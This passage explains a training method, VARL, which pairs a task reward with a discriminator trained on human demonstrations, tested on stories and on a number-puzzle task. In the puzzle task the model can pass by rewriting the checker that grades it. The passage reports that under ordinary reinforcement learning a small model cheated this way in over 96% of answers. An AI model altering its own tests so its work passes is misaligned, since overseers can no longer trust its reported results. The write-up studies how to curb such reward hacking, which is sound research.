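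Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first described each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), using at most three sentences per heading. The discriminator received only these descriptions, not the stories, and predicted whether each described a human story or a machine-generated one.

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories swung between longer and shorter, and they scored lower with the outside judge. Retraining probably sustained the swings. If the machine stories are too long, the discriminator can identify them by length, so the generator learns to write shorter ones. The generator can then overshoot, and the retrained discriminator learns to pick out its stories because they are too short.

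A reward model with a fixed preference for length keeps pushing answers to be longer, whereas a retrained discriminator can switch to favouring shorter ones. Its scores are still a poor training signal, because a good story can score badly for its word count and the generator learns little about plot or character. The descriptions removed most of this length shortcut because they summarised every story at roughly the same length.

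### A checker that the generator can rewrite

The third experiment used a test with a deliberate loophole. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model receives a number puzzle and two files, one for its solution and one for the program that checks it. The model must return both files, so it can cheat by changing the checker to accept anything. Running the original checker on the same solution gives the true result. The cheating rate is the share of solutions that pass the returned checker but fail the original.

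OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations for this task, and 10% of them involved cheating. Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate these demonstrations, then compared VARL with ordinary reinforcement learning on 15,000 puzzles.

Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to rewrite the checker instead of doing the arithmetic. Its cheating rate stayed above 96%, whether training used no KL penalty or a penalty of 0.001 or 0.01. Under VARL, the cheating rate was 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching training with the original checker. Cheating appeared briefly under VARL around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer was machine-generated.

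They think the KL penalty fails because it compares models token by token. A cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens the starting model would have written, so its divergence stays low even though the whole answer has a different purpose. The discriminator judges the two files as a whole.

The penalties were also weak. Suppose the starting model cheats in 1% of its answers. A policy that always cheats but otherwise writes the same way has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward rises from about 0.2 to 1. The coefficient would have to be about 0.17 for cheating to score worse than the starting policy. A coefficient that large might have prevented cheating, but it would also have penalised honest improvement more heavily. On stories, where the researchers tried the same three settings, a stronger penalty kept the output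 somewhat closer to human work but reduced the gain in win rate, and even the strongest did not bring the output as close as VARL did.

### Multiplying and adding the two rewards

VARL needed multiplication to succeed on this task. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and have D = 0.5, while cheating always passes the returned checker but has D = 0.02.

| Way of combining the rewards | Average for honest attempts | Reward for cheating |
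|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 |
| Multiplied | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 |

If the rewards are added, cheating gets more reward than honest attempts until the model can solve more than half of the puzzles honestly. If they are multiplied, an output has to satisfy both judges to get a high reward, so cheating gets less reward than honest attempts from the start. When Damani and colleagues tried adding the rewards, the model could still gain reward by cheating, and performance on this task was substantially worse. Multiplying also removes the need to choose a weight for each reward.

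For bug fixing, the choice of reward made little difference. Small edits look human-written and can pass the tests, so the two rewards mostly favour the same outputs.

### Cheating in the demonstrations

The fall in cheating to 1% is larger than the theory predicts. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat, an ideal discriminator should penalise cheating only when it makes up more than 10% of the generator's passing answers. At a rate of 1%, it would give a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, which would encourage more cheating.

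The store of old outputs may explain the difference. The discriminator kept drawing half of its machine examples from all the outputs that had passed since training began, including those from the outbreak of cheating around step 30. If 30% of those older examples cheated, cheating would make up about 15% of all the machine examples even after the generator had nearly stopped. A cheating answer would then score about 0.39, compared with 0.52 for an honest one. If this is right, the outbreak helped to suppress later cheating, and a generator that had cheated less at the start might have settled at a cheating rate nearer to 10%.

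Damani and colleagues say that VARL's discriminator can discourage reward hacking when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour, but they don't expect VARL to prevent it in every case. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating because it resembled them.

### Thousands of examples and features chosen by hand

Each VARL experiment used 15,000 to 25,000 training examples, and RARO's poetry experiment used about 40,000 poems. An editor with 50 stories could not expect the same results, because a discriminator can memorise 50 stories and then classify everything else as machine work, as the robot discriminator did after memorising 100 arrangements of blocks. Damani and colleagues leave small sets of demonstrations and unreliable checkers to future work. They also say that their stabilising steps reduced but did not eliminate the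 instability of adversarial training.

Someone also has to choose the features. For stories, this meant writing instructions for what Gemini should describe, which is easier than programming measurements of plot or tone. But the same Gemini model was also the outside judge, so a fault it tends to overlook could go unpenalised in both parts of the reward. The discriminator also has no information about anything the descriptions leave out. If they never mention a phrase the generator overuses, the generator can put it in every story without lowering its score for human likeness.
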